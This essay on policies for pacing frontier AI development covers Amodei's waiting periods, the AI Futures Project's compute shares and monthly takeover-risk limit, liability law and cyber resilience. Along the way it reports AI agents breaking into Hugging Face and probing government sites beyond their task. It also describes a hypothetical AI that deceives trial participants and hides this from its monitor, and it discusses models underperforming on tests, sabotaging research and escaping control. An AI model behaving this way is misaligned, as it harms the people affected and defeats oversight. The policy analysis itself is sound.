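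Two developments persuaded Amodei. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gives no calculation for that forecast, but there are some figures for the acceleration. Days after the essay, Anthropic disclosed that Claude could lead about 26% of the company's research and development tasks, up from none in February, according to reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. Leading a task meant finishing complex work from a simple instruction while people supervised. The percentage is probably rough, because a version of Claude did the grading, which people then checked.

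Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, who would make any promise to slow down easier to verify. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Competitors who agree to produce less can violate antitrust law, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

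Altman said he agreed about pacing, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, replied "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Trump rejected the plan, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

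*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. The first would require companies to assess the risks of training a model or using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it. The second and third, outside testing and embedded evaluators, repeat Amodei's earlier proposals. The fourth would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fifth would tie the pace of development to progress on safety.

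That final rule would let the government block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed certain thresholds and its safeguards hadn't kept up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This looks a lot like a conditional training ban, although Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Scher and colleagues would forbid frontier training by default until somebody shows it is safe, while Amodei would allow it until somebody finds the safeguards inadequate. If legislators set the thresholds low enough, though, the two policies could have much the same effect on a company whose safety work had stalled.

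### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. AI can't do that yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon. A ban on all use of AI in AI research would be easy to write into law, but it would also stop much ordinary engineering, since Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own systems.

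Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes a waiting period as a compromise. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Anthropic is adopting a 14-day version for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's view that even a short delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation.

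The delay to research would be shorter than the waiting period, because the previous model could continue the work. Suppose the new model does research twice as fast as the old one. In 90 days, the old model would do what the new one could do in 45, so a 90-day wait would delay research by 45 days. Under Anthropic's own rule, the delay would be a week. If the new model were ten times as fast, a 90-day wait would delay research by 81 days.

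The wait therefore slows development more as AI does more of the research, which is useful. But the delay can never exceed the length of the wait, however dangerous the new model turns out to be, so the agency's power to extend the wait may matter more than the number of days in the statute.

A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the last. Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day rule, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The exemption makes sense because a new model may be the best tool for finding its own faults. But a method that makes a model easier to train safely may also make it easier to train in general, and someone would have to decide which purpose the research served.

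Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks the proposed waits are too short. He says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. By the arithmetic above, he is right that the waiting period wouldn't, unless the agency used its power to extend it. The government could also stop an acceleration by blocking training, but only if it was willing to use that power.

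### The AI Futures Project's four options

Soon after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, offered a more detailed set of proposals in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group prepared it in about a week and calls the proposals tentative. The group would start with the simplest proposals and move on to harder ones as the government gained experience.

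The group is confident that aggressive pacing would make sense by the time of "Automated Coder", the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to pace aggressively now, but all would start moderate pilot schemes immediately.

#### A temporary pause

The simplest option is a pause on making frontier models more capable, including models used only inside a company. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their compute only for inference for outside customers and to leave any spare chips idle. The pause would be a training ban while it lasted, and the group sees it as a stopgap.

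The AI Futures Project identifies two ways companies could keep making progress during a pause in training. They could generate data to use in training afterwards, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. Companies might therefore recover some of the lost progress quickly once training resumed.

#### Minimum shares of compute

For a longer slowdown, the group would regulate how companies divide their compute. At least 70% would go to inference for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. By comparison, Anthropic said in September that it had recently put about 6% of its research and development compute into safety, according to reporter.gr. If all compute not serving customers counts as research and development, the proposal would require at least 83% of it (25 of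 the remaining 30 percentage points) to go to safety.

Auditors inside each company would check that the compute credited to customers really served them. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data. Otherwise a company could hire a contractor to produce training data on the "customer" chips and send it back.

Safety research is harder to audit, because most projects advance both safety and capabilities, and the company knows far more about them than the auditor does. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then pay for the research alone but share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of experiments they had to publish, so the findings might not apply to their real models. The group would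 start with a minimum of about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the minimum once the rules seemed to be working.

The group modelled the full shares taking effect at Automated Coder, assuming that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. In its projections, most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group would prefer to gain that time later, when mistakes could do more damage and more capable AI could help with the safety research.

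The government could raise or lower the shares based on models' measured capabilities, perhaps using the Epoch Capabilities Index. That would give companies a reason to train their models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks evaluators could usually catch this by retraining the models on the tested tasks.

#### Only older models may do AI research

Instead of the compute shares, companies could wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. That is three times the longest initial wait Amodei suggests and nearly 20 times the wait Anthropic has adopted.

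The group's model projects that progress would be faster than under the compute shares while AI is relatively weak, and slower once AI is more capable. The rule would have its greatest effect if AI were very good at speeding up research. People who doubt that it will be might therefore accept the rule, because they would expect it to have little effect. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own aims. The public would probably get each model before the company could use it for research, the reverse of the usual order, which would give outsiders more warning.

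Auditors would have to decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this with practice, and suggests giving them AI to help. They would certainly need that help at Anthropic, which had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering in September, according to reporter.gr. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would be useful but could easily become loopholes, and the group would drop them if they made the rule too easy to evade.

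#### A monthly limit on risk

The group's favourite option, if a government could run it well, is a limit on the risk itself. Several independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates and could forbid any company to exceed 1% a month. A company with a strong safety case (a documented argument that its systems are safe enough) could move faster than a careless one. Companies would also have a reason to choose designs that are easier to monitor, even if they cost more to run.

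To illustrate the limit, the AI Futures Project assumes that the most dangerous period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of takeover. It thinks safety cases could bring that down to about 40%. With three companies at 1% a month each, and assuming that the risks are independent, the total after 17 months is

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) = 1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 0.40.

The group calls this limit "enormously high". American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% chance spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times that per hour.

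The same formula gives the total risk for other periods and limits.

| Duration | One company at 1% a month | Three companies at 1% | Three companies at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6% | 17% | 9% |
| 12 months | 11% | 30% | 17% |
| 17 months | 16% | 40% | 23% |
| 24 months | 21% | 52% | 30% |
| 36 months | 30% | 66% | 42% |

A monthly limit on risk doesn't on its own limit the total risk. If pacing stretched the dangerous period to three years and each company used its full allowance, the risk would reach 66%, not much lower than the 75% the group expects at full speed. Slowing down helps only if the monthly risk falls by more than the period lengthens. A legislature that adopted this scheme would do better to limit the total risk and divide that allowance among the companies, although a fourth company would then need part of what the first three already had.

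The estimates may also be poor. The group points out that METR's Frontier Risk Report contains no numerical estimates of risk, which this scheme would require every month. If one assessor estimated 0.5% and another 2%, most months would pass without disaster either way, so it would take a long time to learn who was more accurate. Companies would press for low estimates. A hostile government could press for high ones against a company it disliked, and it would be hard to prove that the assessors were biased. The compute shares are cruder, but they would apply equally to every frontier company and an auditor could count them.

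### When companies slowed down by themselves

OpenAI stopped developing its newest models in July, after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI stopped again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. Condon reports that OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

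Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times says that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if its safety work isn't far enough along by then. The company also held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though the count doesn't separate serious problems from minor ones. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others will follow, according to InfoCom.

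Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, six weeks now brings about as much progress as three months did then. The company gave up at most that much, because it could still improve its existing models and prepare for the next training run.

Not all of its rivals waited. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google hadn't promised to slow down, so it broke no agreement, but releases like these are the pressure that the employees described in July. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its own September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it paused without knowing whether other companies held themselves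 to similar standards.

At a staff meeting shortly before that pause, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. At about the same time, OpenAI was so short of compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position loses less by pausing training, because it can use the chips to serve paying customers. That doesn't mean OpenAI paused for commercial reasons, but its willingness to pause may depend partly on how short of compute it is.

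The delays show that a company can sometimes slow down unilaterally despite competition, but not that it would give up its place in the race. Anthropic's six-week delay is shorter than the gap the company describes between the leaders. OpenAI's pause is harder to judge. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, it was unclear at the end of November whether the pause was still in effect, which makes it hard for rivals to match.

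Companies that want to slow down together also need a common measure of progress. Hours after Amodei published his five principles, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each capability threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because it finds that models get harder to monitor as they improve.

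OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. According to InfoCom, Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is serious because perplexity is calculated from pretraining loss, which barely differed between GPT-4o and the far more capable o3. OpenAI also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

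### Does pacing leave the danger in place?

Casar answered Amodei's November essay by repeating that Congress must ban AI too powerful for people to control. Sanders compares pacing AI development to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff, according to Common Dreams. His comparison is fair if safety researchers would learn nothing useful from the extra time. Amodei's argument is that they now have models worth studying, and that what they learn can make the next models safer.

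That is a claim about how quickly alignment research can progress, and he offers little evidence for it. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that companies can build AI safely and promises to stop if Anthropic ever concludes otherwise, but doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. This is a good question because one of Amodei's main objections to a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If everyone stopped, that objection would disappear, and he would have to argue from the benefits of AI and his confidence that people can build it safely.

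An example from the AI Futures Project, which supports pacing, may be the best argument for going further. In it, a carefully run risk limit might still leave a 40% chance of losing control of AI for good. The figure is illustrative, and it reflects how long the group thinks the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead over China. The group says an international agreement could add years and perhaps decades. But anyone who finds the numbers believable would have trouble calling the result safe.

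Two of the group's own researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, doubt that regulators could run such a scheme. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine the dangers a model may pose in future, so case-by-case approval could become "safety-washing", in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval. Common Dreams reports this as a criticism of Amodei's plan, but it applies even more directly to a monthly risk limit, which depends on assessors putting a number on those dangers. The compute shares and the nine-month rule would still slow a company down if the assessors were wrong, because neither requires anyone to forecast what a model will do.

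### Who gains from a slower race?

The opposite complaint is that pacing would favor the companies already in front. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that frontier companies can afford large legal teams and would write the rules that keep others out. He also criticizes Amodei for discussing AI alignment at length without addressing how to align the officials who could switch AI off, according to Freedom Bunker.

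Amodei's waiting period gives that complaint little support. It applies to frontier models and to their use in building later frontier models, so a company that makes video tools could probably ignore it. The companies with the best research models would lose the most, since a rival with a weaker model would give up less by waiting.

The compute shares are much easier to criticise on these grounds. An established company can use 70% of its chips to serve paying customers. A new developer has no customers until it has trained a model, so applying the rule to it would leave most of its chips idle. The 5% allowance would also be worth most to the company with the most chips. Legislators could exempt companies until they reached the frontier, but an exempt company could then train at full speed until it was nearly there.

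Other critics object to who is making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but asks why the company now winning it should help set its speed. He wrote in September, when Anthropic was preparing for its November public share sale. Marcus had predicted in June that Anthropic wouldn't slow down. The delay to pretraining is some evidence against his prediction, but a single six-week delay doesn't disprove it, especially since Anthropic chose the length and can end the delay.

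Bullock, who with Winter proposes that governments prepare before regulating, likes most of Amodei's five principles but doesn't trust Anthropic to support them. He says the company has backed only one federal AI bill. Common Dreams describes it as an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. Bullock suggests writing a strong bill that puts Amodei's essay into effect, then asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill. An answer may come soon. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Democrats, whose leaders want AI legislation, take control of both houses of Congress in January.

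## Can liability, insurance and stronger defences replace limits on training?

The Trump administration opposes a ban and compulsory pacing, and would rather rely on lawsuits to keep companies careful. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that holding AI's creators liable for their products is the surest route to safety. Under this approach, a company could train any model it liked but would have to pay for the damage. Other critics of a ban would focus on strengthening society's defences, because they expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do about training.

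### How liability changes a company's choices

A company that trains a risky model keeps the profits, while strangers bear part of the risk. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that this is the central problem of AI policy and that lawsuits should be the main remedy. Governments can tax carbon because economists can estimate the damage from a ton of it, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Nobody can price each risky decision in an AI lab, but a victim can often trace an injury to one model and its developer.

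How careful the company becomes depends on what the victim has to prove. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) explains that in a negligence case, the victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a legally recognised injury. Weil expects carelessness to be very hard to prove. According to *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his longer law review article, the victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system doesn't count as one.

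Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Weil thinks they could extend it to AI systems that nobody can predict or control.

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of damage. Standard precautions costing $1 million would reduce that chance to 6%, and another $1 million of original safety research would reduce it to 2%. Under negligence, a company that takes the standard precautions owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, so the research would save it nothing. Under strict liability, the company would still expect to pay $3 million (6% of $50 million) after taking those precautions, and the research would save it $2 million. This difference matters for frontier AI because the standard precautions are known to be inadequate.

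Weil was replying to the researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. They worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil answers that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise research with wide public benefits. But a developer would pay for all the harm and receive only part of the benefit, so some worthwhile projects would still stop if they received no subsidy.

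Dean Ball objects to holding developers liable for their customers' crimes. His article *Where We Are Headed (Part II)*, in Hyperdimensional, notes that American law has largely protected railways, telephone networks and electricity companies from lawsuits over what their users did. He would still hold a developer liable if a model escaped during internal testing and began to scam people. Ball called that scenario outlandish, but it looks much less outlandish after the summer of 2026.

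### Charging for a catastrophe that hasn't happened

Ordinary damages can't deter a company from risking harm costing far more than everything it owns. Whether the harm comes to $100 billion or $10 trillion, the company goes bankrupt and pays the same. Weil proposes that after a smaller accident, courts charge the company for the larger risk it took by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation.

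In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from the AI that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

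0.002 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $2 billion,

so each participant receives another $20 million.

Those awards would make the developer account for the whole risk only if a case like this were certain to arise. If the chance were one in ten, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. To close the gap, a court would have to award $2 billion divided by the chance of a successful lawsuit.

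| Chance that the system produces a successful lawsuit | Punitive damages needed | For each of 100 plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $2 billion | $20 million |
| 1 in 2 | $4 billion | $40 million |
| 1 in 10 | $20 billion | $200 million |
| 1 in 100 | $200 billion | $2 billion |

By the last row, the award could bankrupt most companies, which is the problem Weil set out to avoid. He accepts that his scheme works badly if smaller accidents are unlikely to come before a catastrophe. Companies might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. He would therefore allow these damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the smaller accidents would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

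Juries would struggle to estimate a probability like the 0.2%. Weil replies that every safety policy rests on some estimate of risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is fair, but a regulator can require a sensible precaution without deciding whether the risk is 0.2% or 0.02%, whereas a jury that chose the lower figure would cut the award from $2 billion to $200 million. The Hugging Face break-in resembles the near misses Weil has in mind, and nobody has published a credible estimate of how much worse it could have been.

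Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. They normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Weil's example uses a multiple of 200. Congress or a state could drop the malice requirement, but neither could remove a constitutional limit by statute. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that harms correlated with a catastrophe may be hard to find, and that such awards would give companies only a vague idea of what to fix.

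### What lawsuits can't reach

Some dangerous acts lead to harm that can't be legally traced back to them. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and its next system hurts someone. Meta contributed to the harm, but no court would hold it responsible. Most advocates of pacing worry about this kind of race, but Weil says in a blog post for LawAI, a legal research institute, that it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to use liability against a company for making one worse.

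Courts are also slow. Judges can't announce a rule before they have a case, and several generations of models may appear before an appeal ends. Weil proposes that legislatures set the rules in advance, because companies take more care when they expect to pay damages. After human extinction or a permanent AI takeover, nobody could sue, and a company that didn't believe in those dangers wouldn't change its behaviour to avoid a lawsuit over them.

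Weil concedes that regulators have no rules that would ensure safety, short of a global ban on models beyond some level of capability. He concludes that developers should bear the risk of catastrophe themselves. A supporter of a ban could accept the same premise and reasonably conclude that nobody should take the risk.

### Bills and cases in 2026

Existing American law may not even cover the simpler cases. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that the main hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them and leave no one liable.

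MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill meant to fill that gap by making some developers and executives criminally liable as well as open to lawsuits. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports on a broader draft by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue. Two other Senate proposals borrow from product liability law, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* and Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explain.

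| Proposal | When a developer would be liable |
|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | It knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan's draft) | Its agent caused harm, even if it took reasonable care |
| AI LEAD Act | Its product had a defective design or inadequate warnings, among other grounds |
| Trump America AI Act (Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft) | Grounds include negligence, strict liability and broken warranties |

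Trahan's draft comes closest to what Weil wants. None of the four has passed, and any that hasn't passed by early January will have to start again in the new Congress.

The White House's support for liability has limits. In March it asked Congress to protect developers from state penalties when other people use their models unlawfully, according to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026). This would still allow a developer to be made to pay when its own agent misbehaves, but a victim of AI-assisted crime might be able to sue only the criminal, who may have no money or be impossible to find.

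Developers are also trying to limit their liability by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes a major provider's terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Blackburn's draft would void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

Most of the cases now in court concern ordinary products. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses 13 complaints filed on 13 and 14 October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety while its chatbots encouraged violence, suicide and delusions, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. The complaints also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa is separately suing over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June,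 so courts in nine states may consider many of the same questions and could answer them differently.

These cases could make chatbots safer, but they will provide little evidence about whether courts can deter a catastrophe, because the plaintiffs are suing over harm that has already happened. The nonprofits that want to halt frontier development are asking a judge for an order rather than damages.

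### What insurers will cover

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and the requirement could apply before training as well as before release. A developer that is careless or doesn't believe in the danger would then have to persuade a more cautious company to insure it. Insurers have worked on safety in other industries. Fire insurers founded the American body that drafts model fire codes, and car insurers paid for the institute whose crash tests influence car design, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

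Many insurers are making it easier to stop covering damage from AI. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 exclusions for generative AI that insurers had filed in 49 states by mid-2026, but adds that few have taken effect so far. Most of the AI risk that insurers carry is still "silent", meaning that their policies neither include nor exclude it.

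Specialist cover exists but is tiny compared with the possible losses. Munich Re, which insures businesses and other insurers, offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models. CSIS puts OpenAI's reported cover at about $300 million. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed.

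Insurers have good reasons for holding back. They can't see which models their customers use or how well they control them, and they have few past losses to base prices on. A fault in one widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once, while insurers normally rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year. Specialist insurers are starting to test customers' systems before covering them, which amounts to a private audit, but this market may take a long time to develop, as cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

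If Congress now required developers to have $5 billion of insurance before training, no insurer could provide it. Weil would let developers set aside their own capital instead, so the richest companies could keep training and everyone else would face something close to a training ban.

The government could insure risks that private companies won't. CSIS suggests preparing a federal backstop like the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to buy insurance and limits what they owe beyond it. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but don't know how to make very capable AI safe, so limiting liability would remove the incentive to find out. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government charge each developer according to its risk. That would preserve the incentive if officials could estimate the risk, but they would face the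 same difficulty as Weil's juries. Neither scheme could compensate anyone if nobody survived. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls literally existential risks "obviously" uninsurable on the commercial market.

### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Anderljung and colleagues, focuses on protecting the people who may be attacked more than on changing developers' incentives. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. Society can prevent a harmful use, stop the use from doing damage, or limit the consequences of the damage. For a cyberattack on a hospital, this might mean policing criminal groups, fixing the hospital's software, and keeping backups and paper records so that doctors can go on working. Governments would repeatedly look for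 new risks, choose responses and put them into effect. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI development, which they expect to become less practical as more people can build advanced systems.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposes using the time before a dangerous AI capability spreads to prepare for it. She calls this time an "adaptation buffer". The first developer to reach such a capability usually needs enormous resources, but the cost then falls quickly, and keeping the capability from everyone else would take ever more intrusive controls. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, training a capability becomes a hundred times cheaper in about 2.6 years, but the buffer could be much shorter if someone steals the model or a competitor publishes a similar one. Anthropic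 deliberately created a buffer when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods even after the technology works. They want resilience to be the main policy, and warn that restricting powerful models to a few companies would create single points of failure. They also doubt that developers can prevent much misuse through safeguards in the model itself. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the email will go to a customer or a fraud victim, but an email filter can check the sender and the links.

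They later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with members of the AI Futures Project, who expect faster change. Both groups agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed "strong AGI" in the near future. The case for relying on resilience therefore depends partly on a forecast that this will not happen, and the speed of AI research in 2026 has made that forecast harder to rely on.

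### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers combined software that companies use to test their own security with cheap open models, or with other models accessed through illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The tools search the internet for exposed systems and try lists of weak passwords. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* names two of them, Artex and Cairn, which anyone can download for free. Some of the attacks broke into organisations' systems or disrupted their services.

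The NCSC said the attackers were finding old vulnerabilities faster, not using new ones, and sometimes identified in minutes a weakness that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. It also said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). This is good evidence for the resilience view, because the defences exist and don't depend on controlling every copy of a model.

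It also counts against a training ban as an answer to this problem. The attackers used models that were already available, and even the strict treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let people keep using today's models. The organisations in the NCSC's reports would still have needed better passwords under a ban, although it might prevent the next generation of attacks.

But organisations had known about passwords for decades. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks that year and classed 80 as nationally significant. These figures predate the autumn rise. A buffer helps only if people use it, and many organisations had already left the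 easiest repairs undone for years.

Organisations' slow adoption of AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring, gives attackers an advantage. Organisations take years to adopt AI, but criminals can do it in an afternoon because they don't need a procurement process and can tolerate a tool that fails most of the time. The hospital they attack may need months to replace an old system.

Governments are trying to help defenders catch up. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes a five-year British programme to automate national cyber defence, and a pilot that used frontier AI to find hundreds of possible flaws in government code. Membership of the NCSC's early warning service rose by 52%. These efforts are useful, but five years is slow when attack tools became common within one autumn. The NCSC can report only the attacks it learns about, and a skilled intruder is more likely to stay hidden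 than someone guessing passwords.

### Pathogens and loss of control

A software company can write a fix once and send it to every customer overnight. People need physical protection from a new pathogen, and that takes much longer to produce and distribute. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, after more than a million people had died. AI might help design the next vaccine, as Jerry Kaplan argues, and shorten the trials, but factories would still have to make billions of doses and clinics would have to give them.

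Some defences work whichever pathogen appears. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments can test wastewater, stockpile good masks and improve the air in buildings. All of these are compatible with keeping training legal and worth having anyway, but most take years to spread widely. A buffer of a few months is enough for a bank to repair its software, but it might achieve very little against an engineered virus. Limits on training and release are therefore easier to justify for biological capabilities than for most hacking skills, because every extra year allows more time to put the slower defences in place.

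Loss of control fits Toner's timetable even less well. Her buffer begins when the first developer reaches a capability and ends when others can copy it. That gives society time to prepare for misuse by the others, but the first developer's own model could escape on the first day.

Ordinary security would still help against a model of limited ability. Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation told Keith's panel that Hugging Face had repelled OpenAI's agents, although OpenAI acknowledges that the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Strong passwords, isolated networks and manual controls on power stations hinder escaped AIs as well as criminals. Miotti and other supporters of a ban believe that a superintelligence would get past any such defence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence gives an AI power so easily, because people can limit what it has permission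 to do.

The autumn's attacks can't settle their disagreement, because people were directing fairly ordinary models. But Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the AI Futures Project that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. Better defences outside the company wouldn't reveal it, so even a strategy built on resilience needs someone who can see what is happening inside.

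## Do the alternatives survive competition between countries?

Auditors inside American AI companies can't tell Washington what Chinese companies are doing. Critics of restraint say that if America slows down and China doesn't, China will build the most powerful systems first. Free Beacon calls a one-sided slowdown unilateral disarmament. It points out that Chinese hackers have already used a hacking system built on an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites, and says no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools now.

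The objection that other countries would pull ahead is strongest against a national training ban, which would stop frontier development in America while it continued in China. Waiting periods, compute shares and risk limits would slow American development without stopping it. A release rule reduces a company's sales but lets it keep improving its models internally, while disclosure and audits mostly take staff time. Stronger defences don't slow development at all. So a person who opposes a ban because of China has much less reason to oppose audits. However, the policies most compatible with competition also do the least to slow it.

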